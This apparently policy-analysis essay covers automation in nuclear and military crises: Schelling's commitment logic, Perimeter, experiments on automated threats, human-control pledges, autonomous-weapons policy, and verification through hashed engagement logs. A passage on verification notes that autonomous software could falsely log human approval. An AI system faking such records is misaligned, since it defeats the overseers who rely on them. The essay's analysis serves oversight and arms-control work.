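Hardly any of this work tests a person and a machine together, although armed forces are more likely to use AI that way. In the aircraft-identification experiments, people received AI advice and some followed it when it was wrong, but nobody had to decide whether to shoot. Results for people alone and models alone are not enough to predict how the two would perform together. Suppose that, in a crisis where attacking would be a mistake, officials recommend an attack in 20 per cent of games and a model does so in 60 per cent. If an attack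 requires both to agree, and their mistakes are independent, it happens in 12 per cent of games. If the officials instead follow the model's advice half the time and their own judgment otherwise, it happens in 40 per cent.

To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers could give the same crisis to officials alone, to a model alone and to officials with the model's advice. League and Dawson argue that future decisions will probably come from teams of people and machines, but the three studies they propose would all use AI players.

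## Promising to automate and promising to keep humans in control

Schelling also supplied the main theoretical argument for taking a decision away from people. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and few people believe that a sensible leader would carry out a ruinous one. Suppose the prime minister in the island dispute warns that any landing will mean nuclear war. The island is worth 40 and a war would mean a loss of at least 80, so the neighbour can expect the prime minister to reconsider once its troops are ashore. If software would launch the missiles as soon as the troops landed, and nobody could stop it, reconsidering would make no difference.

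In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called this "the old business of burning bridges". If an army can retreat across a bridge, the enemy has reason to keep advancing in the hope that it will. If the army burns the bridge, it has to fight any further advance, so the enemy must decide whether to start a battle. Schelling thought that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other the "last clear chance" to avoid it, a phrase he borrowed from accident law.

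He was thinking mainly of American promises to allies. Nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, but he had heard French people doubt that it would fire missiles at Russia for the sake of France. To make such promises believable, a government may have to give up options it would be tempted to use. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, did this by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island from which he could hardly have evacuated them under fire. If China attacked, they would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them.

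As early as 1959, Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling doubted that the American government should rely on a ritual like that. But he conceded that it would not be crazy for a government to make itself unable to back out of a nuclear threat, if the arrangement could be made credible and if Soviet leaders understood exactly what would trigger it and had control over themselves.

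### The threat that leaves something to chance

A government may also threaten a risk of war rather than certain war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell Schelling's example of two mountaineers tied together, one of whom wants a concession from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die, but the climber who wants the concession can move towards the edge, where a slip is more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

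Suppose each government would lose 100 in a war, and the island is worth 40 to the prime minister but only 20 to the neighbour. To have the island, the prime minister should be willing to run a risk of war of up to 40 per cent, and the neighbour a risk of up to 20 per cent. If the prime minister creates a 30 per cent risk, for example by putting the fleet on automatic fire around the island, the neighbour should give way without the prime minister having to threaten to start a war on purpose.

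The climber's threat is hard to reconcile with Schelling's case for restraint, because it depends on the chance of a war that nobody chose. Locks, secure forces and time to check an alarm all reduce that chance. Gavin made the same complaint when he wrote that Schelling worked against his own advice.

The conflict is narrower than it seems, though, because a threat depends on the difference between the risk of war if the neighbour lands and the risk if it stays at home. Say the automated fleet has a 30 per cent chance of starting a war if the neighbour lands and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. Staying at home then cuts the risk by 29 percentage points, which is worth more to the neighbour than the island. But if the fleet is so prone to error that it has a 15 per cent chance of starting a war even when the neighbour stays at home, staying there cuts the risk by only 15 points, and the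 neighbour might as well land. It might also strike first, for the reasons given in the earlier arithmetic about fear.

An unreliable machine is therefore both dangerous and ineffective as a threat. A sensor that never made mistakes would allow both commitment, which requires a high chance of response to the forbidden act, and restraint, which requires a low chance of response to anything else.

### Automating only the response to an unmistakable attack

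No such sensor exists, but some events are much harder to mistake than others. A satellite can register sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile, whereas several nuclear explosions on a country's own soil would shake the ground, raise the air pressure and release radiation in different places at once. A government could therefore automate only its retaliation for such explosions and leave every decision about warnings to people.

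The threat to retaliate for an attack on the homeland needs automation least. Schelling started from the premise that people believe a country will defend its homeland even if it says nothing. They doubt threats over allies, borders and islands, where the forbidden act can be confused with something else. Fishermen may turn out to be soldiers, or a patrol plane may be a few kilometres off course. Automation therefore adds the most credibility where its trigger is least reliable. The exception is when an enemy hopes to prevent retaliation for an attack on the homeland by killing the leaders before they can order it, because automation then makes up for the leaders' absence rather than for doubts about their will.

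Schelling described a much milder automatic device in a footnote. A crowd won't believe that tanks sent to control a riot will fire, because the threat is too extreme, so a mildly electrified bumper protects the tanks. The bumper works without anyone deciding to use it, and a mistake gives somebody a mild shock. The frigate's captain could do something similar by letting the ship automatically jam the radio link of any drone that comes too close, while keeping the missiles on "ask". An automatic response is easier to defend when a mistaken one does little harm and the ship can stop it at once.

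Setting the missiles to "fire" and announcing it on the radio fails Schelling's two conditions. The neighbour's pilots might hear the announcement and stay away, but it can't deter an airliner crew with a broken radio, who wouldn't hear it, or a pilot with a faulty compass, who wouldn't know it applied. The neighbour's captain may also know the same tactic. If both ships announce automatic fire in the same hour, each has tried to leave the other the last clear chance to avoid a clash, and neither has it.

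Another advantage of a burnt bridge over a software setting is that the enemy can see it. The prime minister could announce that nobody can stop the missiles while secretly keeping a way to stop them. Schelling expected the Soviet government to suspect that the Americans would find such a way to give it what his children called "one more chance".

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the closest known thing to an automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it stayed off until someone turned it on. It then monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear attack. If these indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it had no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch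 to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Nicholas Thompson adds in his 2009 *Wired* article, on which their account draws, that Perimeter would stand down if the link stayed open and no further signs of attack arrived for between 15 minutes and an hour. If the officers in the bunker decided to launch, they would send up special rockets that broadcast the order by radio to any surviving missiles.

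On this account Perimeter kept a human in the loop, because the machine handed authority to a person, who then used it. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), writes that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership wanted people in the chain. Those people may have had little room for judgment, since they would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, and with little means of checking a machine's report that Moscow had been destroyed. A Patriot crew with one screen and no radio is in a similar position.

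The two automatic conditions were also less independent than they look. An accidental nuclear explosion at a base near the command posts could have met both by setting off the sensors and cutting the line. The only remaining protections would then have been the first condition, that nobody turned the system on without good reason, and the officers in the bunker.

Other details remain in dispute. In 1993 Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, called Perimeter a doomsday machine in an American newspaper. That term fits a fully automatic system better than the one Thompson and Hoffman describe. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it works, how Russia has changed it, or whether it now runs all the time.

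The best defence of Perimeter is that it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, made this argument to Thompson. A leader who has fifteen minutes to act on a radar report, and who expects to be dead in twenty, may launch for fear that nobody will be able to retaliate afterwards. With Perimeter available, that leader could turn it on and wait. If the report turned out to be wrong, there would be no explosions to trigger a launch. The leader could keep the ability to retaliate while being, in Schelling's phrase, "too wise" to launch on a warning.

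This is a good argument, but it applies only to some leaders. Perimeter could calm a leader who worried about going unavenged, but one who hoped to save cities by destroying enemy missiles on the ground had as much reason to hurry as before. In the island example, the prime minister preferred to strike first when an attack was likely because doing so reduced the damage from 100 to 80, and a guarantee of posthumous revenge changes neither number.

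Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could not have frightened the American government into anything. American planners also could not have known from it that a strike on Moscow's command posts was pointless, though knowing this would have made both sides safer. According to Thompson, Soviet leaders built Perimeter partly to deter themselves, so this is also an argument about restraint rather than commitment.

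Whether Perimeter would have calmed Soviet leaders depends on when they would have activated it. Schwartz and Horowitz mention VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness, and its bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise. Leaders who relied on a program like that might have turned Perimeter on often, and each activation would have removed one of the conditions that protected against an accident.

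Some Americans have wanted a system like the Soviet Perimeter. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that stealthy and very fast weapons were leaving a president too little time to respond to an attack, and that the United States might need an automated response based on AI. Schelling proposed solving the same problem by buying forces that could survive the attack.

### Whether people believe an automated threat

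Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument about commitment on people such a threat would target. In September 2023, 800 British citizens read a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. After answering questions about it, they read a second version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of a NATO missile or air strike on those troops. About half read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and the rest read that Russia's AI would launch automatically, with a computer making the final decision.

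After the vague warning, 35 per cent of respondents thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it. After an explicit nuclear threat, 56 per cent did, and support for defying the threat fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the computer was in charge than when Putin was. They also put the chance of a mistaken launch, even if NATO obeyed every demand, about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the threat when the computer was in charge, compared with 11 per cent when Putin was.

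A second experiment, on about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in people's willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers put the softer wording to 117 members of the British parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

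| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying it (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, although they did not find it significantly more credible or more accident-prone. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought voters would forgive a retreat from a machine.

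These answers look odd, because an MP's willingness to comply with a threat should depend on how much danger NATO avoids by complying. With Putin in charge, compliance lowered the MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use from 38.5 to 26.3 per cent, or about 12 points. With the computer in charge, compliance lowered the estimate by about 11 points. In the first public experiment, automation likewise raised the estimated danger of complying by about as much as the danger of defying. On these figures, automation increased the perceived danger without giving anyone a better reason to comply, yet some people became more willing to do so.

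The experiments do not establish that automated threats work. The effect on the MPs is small, and the reported significance tests check only for a difference above zero, which makes them easier to pass than two-sided tests. The story also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to prove this, which is the hardest practical problem. Still, the experiments offer some encouragement, and a leader could be tempted to automate without good evidence. The trigger in the story is also a dangerous kind, because it depends on a warning system correctly recognising NATO missiles or aircraft.

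Explicit nuclear threats had drawbacks for the side making them. Compared with the vague warning, they led the public to see Russia as more threatening, favour more military spending and lose interest in nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these reactions. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated systems and suggest international limits to remove the temptation.

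### American and Chinese promises on nuclear weapons

Unlike Khrushchev, some governments have promised to keep humans in control. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, commits the United States to keeping a person in the loop, without exception, at every step that is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

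Because the promise includes the word "informing", it covers the warning on which a president would act as well as the launch order. The president should therefore not be warned of an attack by software alone. The review does not specify how long the person in the loop must have or what else that person must be able to see, so an officer who passed on every alarm within two seconds would satisfy the text.

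A later administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress. The framework that accompanied Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security supported this review's promise to keep a human in control by barring agencies from using AI to remove that human. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. The rescission is not a new nuclear policy, but it leaves the rule written down in fewer places.

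Congress has written part of the promise to keep humans in control into law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that went further. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not for choosing nuclear targets, a use that a separate bill would have banned. At that point it was still uncertain whether the draft would pass Congress.

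The best-known international statement came from a meeting between Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House account, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. It doesn't define its terms or provide for inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later. It is still valuable because China, which had been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with the United States at all, made the commitment in public and would face some embarrassment if it went back on it.

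France and Britain have made similar commitments. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is missing from the list of four countries that Schwartz and Horowitz give.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

For other weapons, the main American text is the Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, to mines or to unarmed vehicles.

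According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, the requirement means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The agency says this does not put a human in the loop, though many people take the requirement to mean that somebody approves each shot. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Yet a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

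If the Congressional Research Service is right, a captain who judges the strait safe at dusk and then sets the missiles to "fire" for the night has complied with the directive, but if the official is right, the captain has broken it. The agency's reading fits the text better, since the directive has a category for weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. An ally or an adversary trying to learn what American ships will do can find support for either reading.

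The directive may soon be replaced. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the deadline was 3 September. Until a replacement is public, outsiders can hold the Pentagon only to the 2023 wording. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that these risks included unintended harm to American and allied troops, which happened with Patriot.

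The Pentagon has also pressed companies to relax their own rules. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against it.

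The Senate committee's draft would have left less room to interpret "appropriate." It repeated the phrase but also required that operators be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data from it, intervene or shut it down, and fall back on manual control. It also called for a collection of reports on failures and near misses, something the warning system of the 1970s lacked. The committee assigned realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon.

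### What Geneva decided

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They had discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. On the last day they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). They chose "elaborate" because Russia would not accept "negotiate", which would have implied a treaty. Russia had already held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russian and American opposition.

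The conference did not settle what the instrument will contain, and it left to a future meeting whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. It is still undecided whether a person will have to approve each attack, be able to stop one, or only decide to deploy the weapon. The decision requires consensus, so a single government can block it. Løvold quotes campaigners who expect years of discussion without a result, while a more hopeful reader could point out that the states have at least agreed to write something down.

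Even a strong text from this forum might do little for crisis stability. The convention deals with conventional weapons, so it would not cover a system like Perimeter. It also grew out of humanitarian law, whose main concern is harm to civilians and needless suffering. Rules that kept autonomous weapons out of cities could still allow an encounter between two drone swarms over empty sea, which would threaten few civilians.

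### Checking a promise about software

Suppose the two governments in the island dispute agree anyway that a person will approve every missile launched in the strait. The neighbour's inspectors board the frigate and find a console, an officer and a switch set to "ask". After they leave, a sailor can turn the switch or load different software, so inspecting the software would prove little. No navy would willingly show a rival the code that selects its missiles' targets, because the rival could learn how to evade the missiles or trigger a launch.

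Hardware can provide some evidence that a drone operates without human control. A drone with no radio receiver cannot have a person approving its targets after launch, so a ban on such drones would be partly checkable. Investigators can also look for a powerful onboard computer in wreckage. But even an excellent radio link does not show that a person is approving the drone's targets.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A navy would keep evidence of how it used its weapons, rather than having to prove beforehand what they can do. For each engagement, the weapon system would record what the operator saw, when the operator approved the attack and what the weapon then did. Software would reduce the record to a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anybody alters even one digit of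 the record. The navy would keep the record secret and store the hash somewhere safe from its own tampering, such as in a sealed device or with an international body.

If the neighbour later claimed that a ship had fired without human approval, inspectors could ask for that one record, recompute its hash and compare it with the stored one. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the night of the firing, and the navy would have revealed one engagement instead of its whole fire-control program.

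A match would not show that the record was true when the system made it, because software that fires by itself can also write "approved by the officer of the watch" and a plausible time. To make false entries harder, the console could require a physical key or a fingerprint, and inspectors could compare the record with radio traffic, radar data from other ships and the crew's testimony. A navy could also fail to record an engagement, so someone has to compare the number of records with the number of missiles missing from the stores or with missile debris in the sea.

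An inspector might learn more from the records about the quality of human control than about whether it existed. If an officer approved 50 proposed shots in a row, each within a second of its appearing, the inspector would have good reason to think the officer was not checking them. Nothing in the American or Chinese promises would expose this. The Senate draft would require records of "target selection data and logic", which would help with an American inquiry, but as the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft does not provide for showing them to another country.

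Such a scheme suits a long war better than a crisis. Suppose a navy carries out 200 engagements in a year, 10 of them without human approval, and inspectors examine 20 records at random. If the records are accurate, the inspectors have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one violation, which might be enough to discourage cheating. But in the strait there may be only one engagement, on the twenty-second night, and the neighbour will want to know within the hour whether somebody ordered it. The prime minister would have to agree to hand over the record of a missile launch while the two countries were close to war, and the neighbour would have to believe it.

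## When automation added to human judgment makes a crisis safer

Suppose the frigate's navy keeps the missile system set to ask before firing, and spends its money on automated tools that help the officer who has to answer but can't fire a missile themselves. It could buy software that compares radar tracks with airline timetables, a radio that automatically hails unidentified aircraft, or a lock that keeps the missiles from launching without the captain's code.

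Automation is additive if it gives a human decision-maker time, information or an extra check and leaves the decision to use force with that person. This means that no weapon may fire unless someone with the authority to decide has approved it, and that person must be better able to judge than before the tool was introduced. A navy that installs airline timetable software but dismisses the sailor who monitored airliners' radio calls may not meet the second requirement, because the officer has gained one source of information and lost another.

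### Four hard cases

A missile-warning classifier is software that identifies whether a flash on a satellite's sensor comes from a rocket motor. A faster classifier would save little time in detecting a launch. Sankaran (2019) writes in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* that American satellites pick up a launch within seconds, while the missile takes between 8 and 35 minutes to arrive. The classifier could save more time in checking whether an alarm is real. In Barrett and colleagues' model, about 40 per cent of false alarms are still unresolved after 3.25 minutes. If a classifier cut the average checking time from 3.5 minutes to two, that share would fall to about 20 per cent. The classifier adds to officers' judgment if they see its result beside the sensor data and can disagree with it.

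A tool that ranks targets is harder to classify. The Forge describes Lavender, an Israeli system that generated more than 37,000 potential targets early in the war in Gaza. According to the magazine +972, on whose reporting The Forge relies, people spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target before authorising a strike. Lavender passes the first test because a person made every decision, but it fails the second because the length of the list left reviewers little time to find a reason not to strike. A ranking tool could pass both tests if, for example, the frigate's console put the least certain tracks at the top of the screen so that the officer spent longer on them.

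A lock that blocks unauthorised launches is a clear example of automation that makes a crisis safer, because it stops people without the authority to order a launch and leaves the decision with those who have it.

The hardest case is a program that can veto a launch but never start one. Suppose the prime minister orders a strike, and the program blocks the order because no sensor supports the alarm. No weapon can fire without a human decision, but the prime minister no longer has final authority. The program is therefore additive only if the prime minister can overrule it, perhaps by repeating the order with a second minister present. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak that overrules only other software does not reduce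 anyone's authority.

### Conditions that depend on the tool

To make a crisis safer, a tool that passes both tests must also allow more time for a decision, a condition that appears often in the literature. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that quicker recognition of a launch could give leaders back some of the time that faster missiles take away, so they can reason slowly instead of reacting. Chatham House (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also expects inadvertent escalation to become much less likely if AI in warning systems extends decision time.

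Automating the launch itself can also give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz and colleagues recount that after the Cold War the United States and Russia reportedly stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Automation let either country restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds, which made the change easier to accept. But Russian missiles reportedly also revert to their wartime targets if they launch without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States. Each step that automation removes from a launch lets a leader think longer before ordering one, but it also removes a chance for someone to catch a mistake.

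The tool's errors should be independent of its user's, because a tool that shares an officer's blind spots adds as little as an officer who always defers to the tool. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asks for something close to this, that leaders always be able to check an AI system's conclusions against other independent sources. Independence from the user is a further inference, based on the fact that two checks are less likely to fail together when their errors are independent.

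Sankaran proposes a program that could give officers who fear an attack reasons to think the alarm is false. Engineers would train it on past false alarms and early-warning failures. Fear would not distort its reading of the data, so it might be right when a frightened crew is wrong. Aboard the Vincennes, it could have kept reporting that the aircraft was climbing.

Such a program is difficult to train because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, and a program trained only on false alarms has no basis for recognising a real one. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to use simulations, which reflect what their designers expect an attack to look like. If the designers believe, as Petrov did, that a nuclear war would begin with a massive strike, the program may classify a small first strike as a false alarm for the same reason he would have.

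NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, considers AI decision-support tools relatively low-risk and probably stabilising. VRYAN, a Soviet decision-support program meant to warn of a first strike, is a clear counter-example, because its biased data gave Soviet leaders little that could contradict their fears. Horowitz and colleagues add that many of these leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them readier to believe a number than an analyst.

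It also helps if the tool can stop force but not start it. This is mostly an inference from the case of joint authority in the island example, where a second party that could only refuse reduced the number of mistaken launches. When such a tool fails, the shot usually comes late or not at all. Horowitz and colleagues discuss uncrewed bombers whose software could send them home if they lost radio contact, much as Strategic Air Command's crews turned back unless they received a special order. They warn that this cannot guarantee control. In 2011, for example, an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, which gained access to its sensitive technology. A veto also carries the risk that an enemy could trigger it by hacking and so disarm the country.

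Finally, the user has to know the tool's limits, as Horowitz and many others stress. The wording of an alarm affects this. The Soviet system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues think that the word "flash" would have made it easier to doubt the machine, but would have given the officer the extra step of working out what the flash meant.

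Operators with manual control still need to know how the automation will behave. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, were flying manually but did not understand how the aircraft's automation would respond to the conditions around them. In nuclear warning, nobody can fully have this knowledge, because no one has seen how a classifier performs in a nuclear crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reports that speakers at its workshops worried more about AI outputs meant for a rapid decision than about those people can validate without time pressure.

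### Conditions outside the tool

Automation can make a crisis safer only if the country's forces can survive without an instant response. This is Schelling's condition, and it applies to software as much as to radar. A tool that takes six minutes to resolve an alarm is useless, however accurate it is, if the prime minister's missiles will be destroyed in five, but it may prevent a war if they are on submarines.

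China shows how a government without that security may use similar technology. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Chinese officials feared their warning systems would miss a surprise attack, and worried about this more than about a false alarm. They were investing in AI partly to help troops identify a disarming attack and respond to it sooner. Engineers with those priorities would set a classifier to report more of the doubtful flashes, and the military would use the time it saved to respond sooner.

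Some automation could make forces more secure but harder to control. The American B-2 bomber's longest missions have lasted about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80. A small nuclear power that kept armed drones in the air would be harder to disarm, so its leaders might feel less pressure to hurry. But nobody would be aboard to stop a malfunction or disconnect a hacked computer. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, would need more than a day and a half to reach New York at its reported top speed, and might arrive after Russia and the United States had agreed to stop fighting.

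The adversary also has to see or infer the restraint. Schelling argued that an enemy is less afraid to wait if it knows the other country can wait too. Submarines at sea provide that reassurance, because the enemy knows they exist even if it cannot find them. Software is less visible. Horowitz and colleagues compare a secret automated threat to tearing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken without being able to throw it out of the window. One can infer that hidden restraint has the same weakness. A veto program known only inside the command post may stop its owner from launching by mistake, but it does not reassure the adversary.

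### Permissive action links

The permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, is the clearest case of automation that restrains people. Later American versions block further attempts after a few wrong codes. If a code has six digits and the lock allows ten attempts, a thief guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. A thief with 100 such weapons would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening at least one.

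The lock rejects a wrong code automatically, so a persuasive general or a frightened crew cannot argue their way past it. The general in *Red Alert* could not have used his weapons if somebody else had held the codes. But the lock checks only whether the user is authorized, so it offers no protection against a mistaken order from a president who has the codes and believes a false alarm.

Whether code locks on nuclear weapons make a crisis safer also depends on how secure the forces are. Horowitz and colleagues cite Scott Sagan's view that no nuclear force can perfectly meet the demand that its weapons always work on a valid order and never work otherwise. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war will worry more about weapons failing to work when ordered. It may therefore hand out the codes early in a crisis, and the locks then no longer restrain the people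 who have the codes.

Horowitz suggests that rivals may find it easiest to share modern equivalents of these locks, which improve safety without improving capabilities. A country loses little if its rival's warheads become harder to steal. He concedes that nobody yet knows how this would work for AI, where a technique that makes a rival's system more reliable may also make it a better weapon.

### Trust that outruns performance

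In a later article in the *Texas National Security Review* (Spring 2026), Horowitz, a co-author of *A Stable Nuclear Future*, divides the life of a new technology into three periods. In the automation bias period, people expect more of the technology than it can deliver and stop looking for its errors. Accidents and disappointment then lead to a trust gap, when people rely on the technology too little even as it improves. Experience eventually brings a calibrated period, when trust roughly matches performance. He thinks the danger to stability is greatest in the automation bias period.

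Suppose an officer working alone would reject 80 of every 100 false alarms, an early version of a tool would reject 50, and a mature version would reject 90. Suppose also that the officer's errors are independent of the tool's.

| What the officer does | False alarms accepted, early tool | False alarms accepted, mature tool |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the tool | 50 | 10 |
| Ignores the tool | 20 | 20 |
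| Accepts an alarm only if the tool does too | 10 | 2 |

Obeying the early tool is much worse than having no tool. If the officer ignores the mature tool, 18 false alarms get through that the two together would have stopped. Requiring an alarm to pass both checks will also stop more warnings of real attacks, a risk that a country with secure forces can better tolerate.

Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with the Union Army in the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when the war began, but leading generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably made the army less effective. He acknowledges that a small gap can be useful in missile warning, because an officer who slightly underrates a good classifier will keep checking it.

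In the 2019 paper, the two errors occur in roughly the opposite order. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that people are slow to trust a machine but become willing to surrender their judgment once they believe it works. They also warned that good performance in peacetime could lull leaders into relying on a system that nobody had tested in a crisis. On this account, experience can cause excessive trust, whereas in the 2026 article experience mostly corrects it.

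Which account is right probably depends on the kind of experience users have. People who use a bank's fraud software see it handle real fraud every day, so they learn when it fails. Officers who work with a missile-warning classifier for thirty years without an attack learn only how it behaves when there is none, so the 2019 account seems the better guide there. Horowitz calls his curve notional and says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. His main remedy is to train users in what algorithms can and cannot do, which would help under either account.

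### Why insecure states may automate more

The two papers agree that a government may accept dangerous automation if it fears losing its weapons or its leaders, because a better chance of retaliating could be worth a higher risk of accidents. A state that is confident of its second-strike capability has little to gain from a faster but less reliable system. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by such systems than the United States is.

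American behaviour fits the prediction. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of the B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop". *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Russia, which worries about American missile defences, has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo.

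Another explanation Horowitz offers for this pattern is that autocratic leaders distrust their own officers, and automation leaves fewer people who could disobey an order to launch. Russia and North Korea are both autocratic and worried about stronger opponents, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which motive matters more. China does not fit either explanation well. It is an autocracy with fears about its arsenal, yet it has promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, though a promise is weak evidence of what its forces do.

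If governments adopt risky automation mainly because they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, those most likely to adopt it are also those for which adding automation to human judgment works least well. A few missiles that can survive an attack may then reduce the danger more than a rule about software. A stronger country would also have a reason not to threaten a weaker one's retaliatory forces, because the weaker country may respond by automating them.

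### Devices that adversaries share

A hotline lets a leader hear the other government's account of what it meant to do, which no sensor can provide. But the frigate's captain has 160 seconds, too little time for a question to travel through two capitals. The Forge therefore suggests extending hotlines to the operational levels of armed forces, so that a captain could reach the neighbour's naval headquarters directly.

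The United States and China have moved in this direction. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that after a summit in September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement gave few details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue that a communication line is more useful if people already use it. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that in November the American treasury secretary announced a further understanding between the two presidents on human involvement in military AI decisions.

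Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The older agreement dealt with warships that might misread each other's movements. It relied on notification and shared information, and the two navies promised not to stage mock attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. Horowitz thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The new agreement would give rivals a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy, and encourage them to tell each other when one malfunctions.

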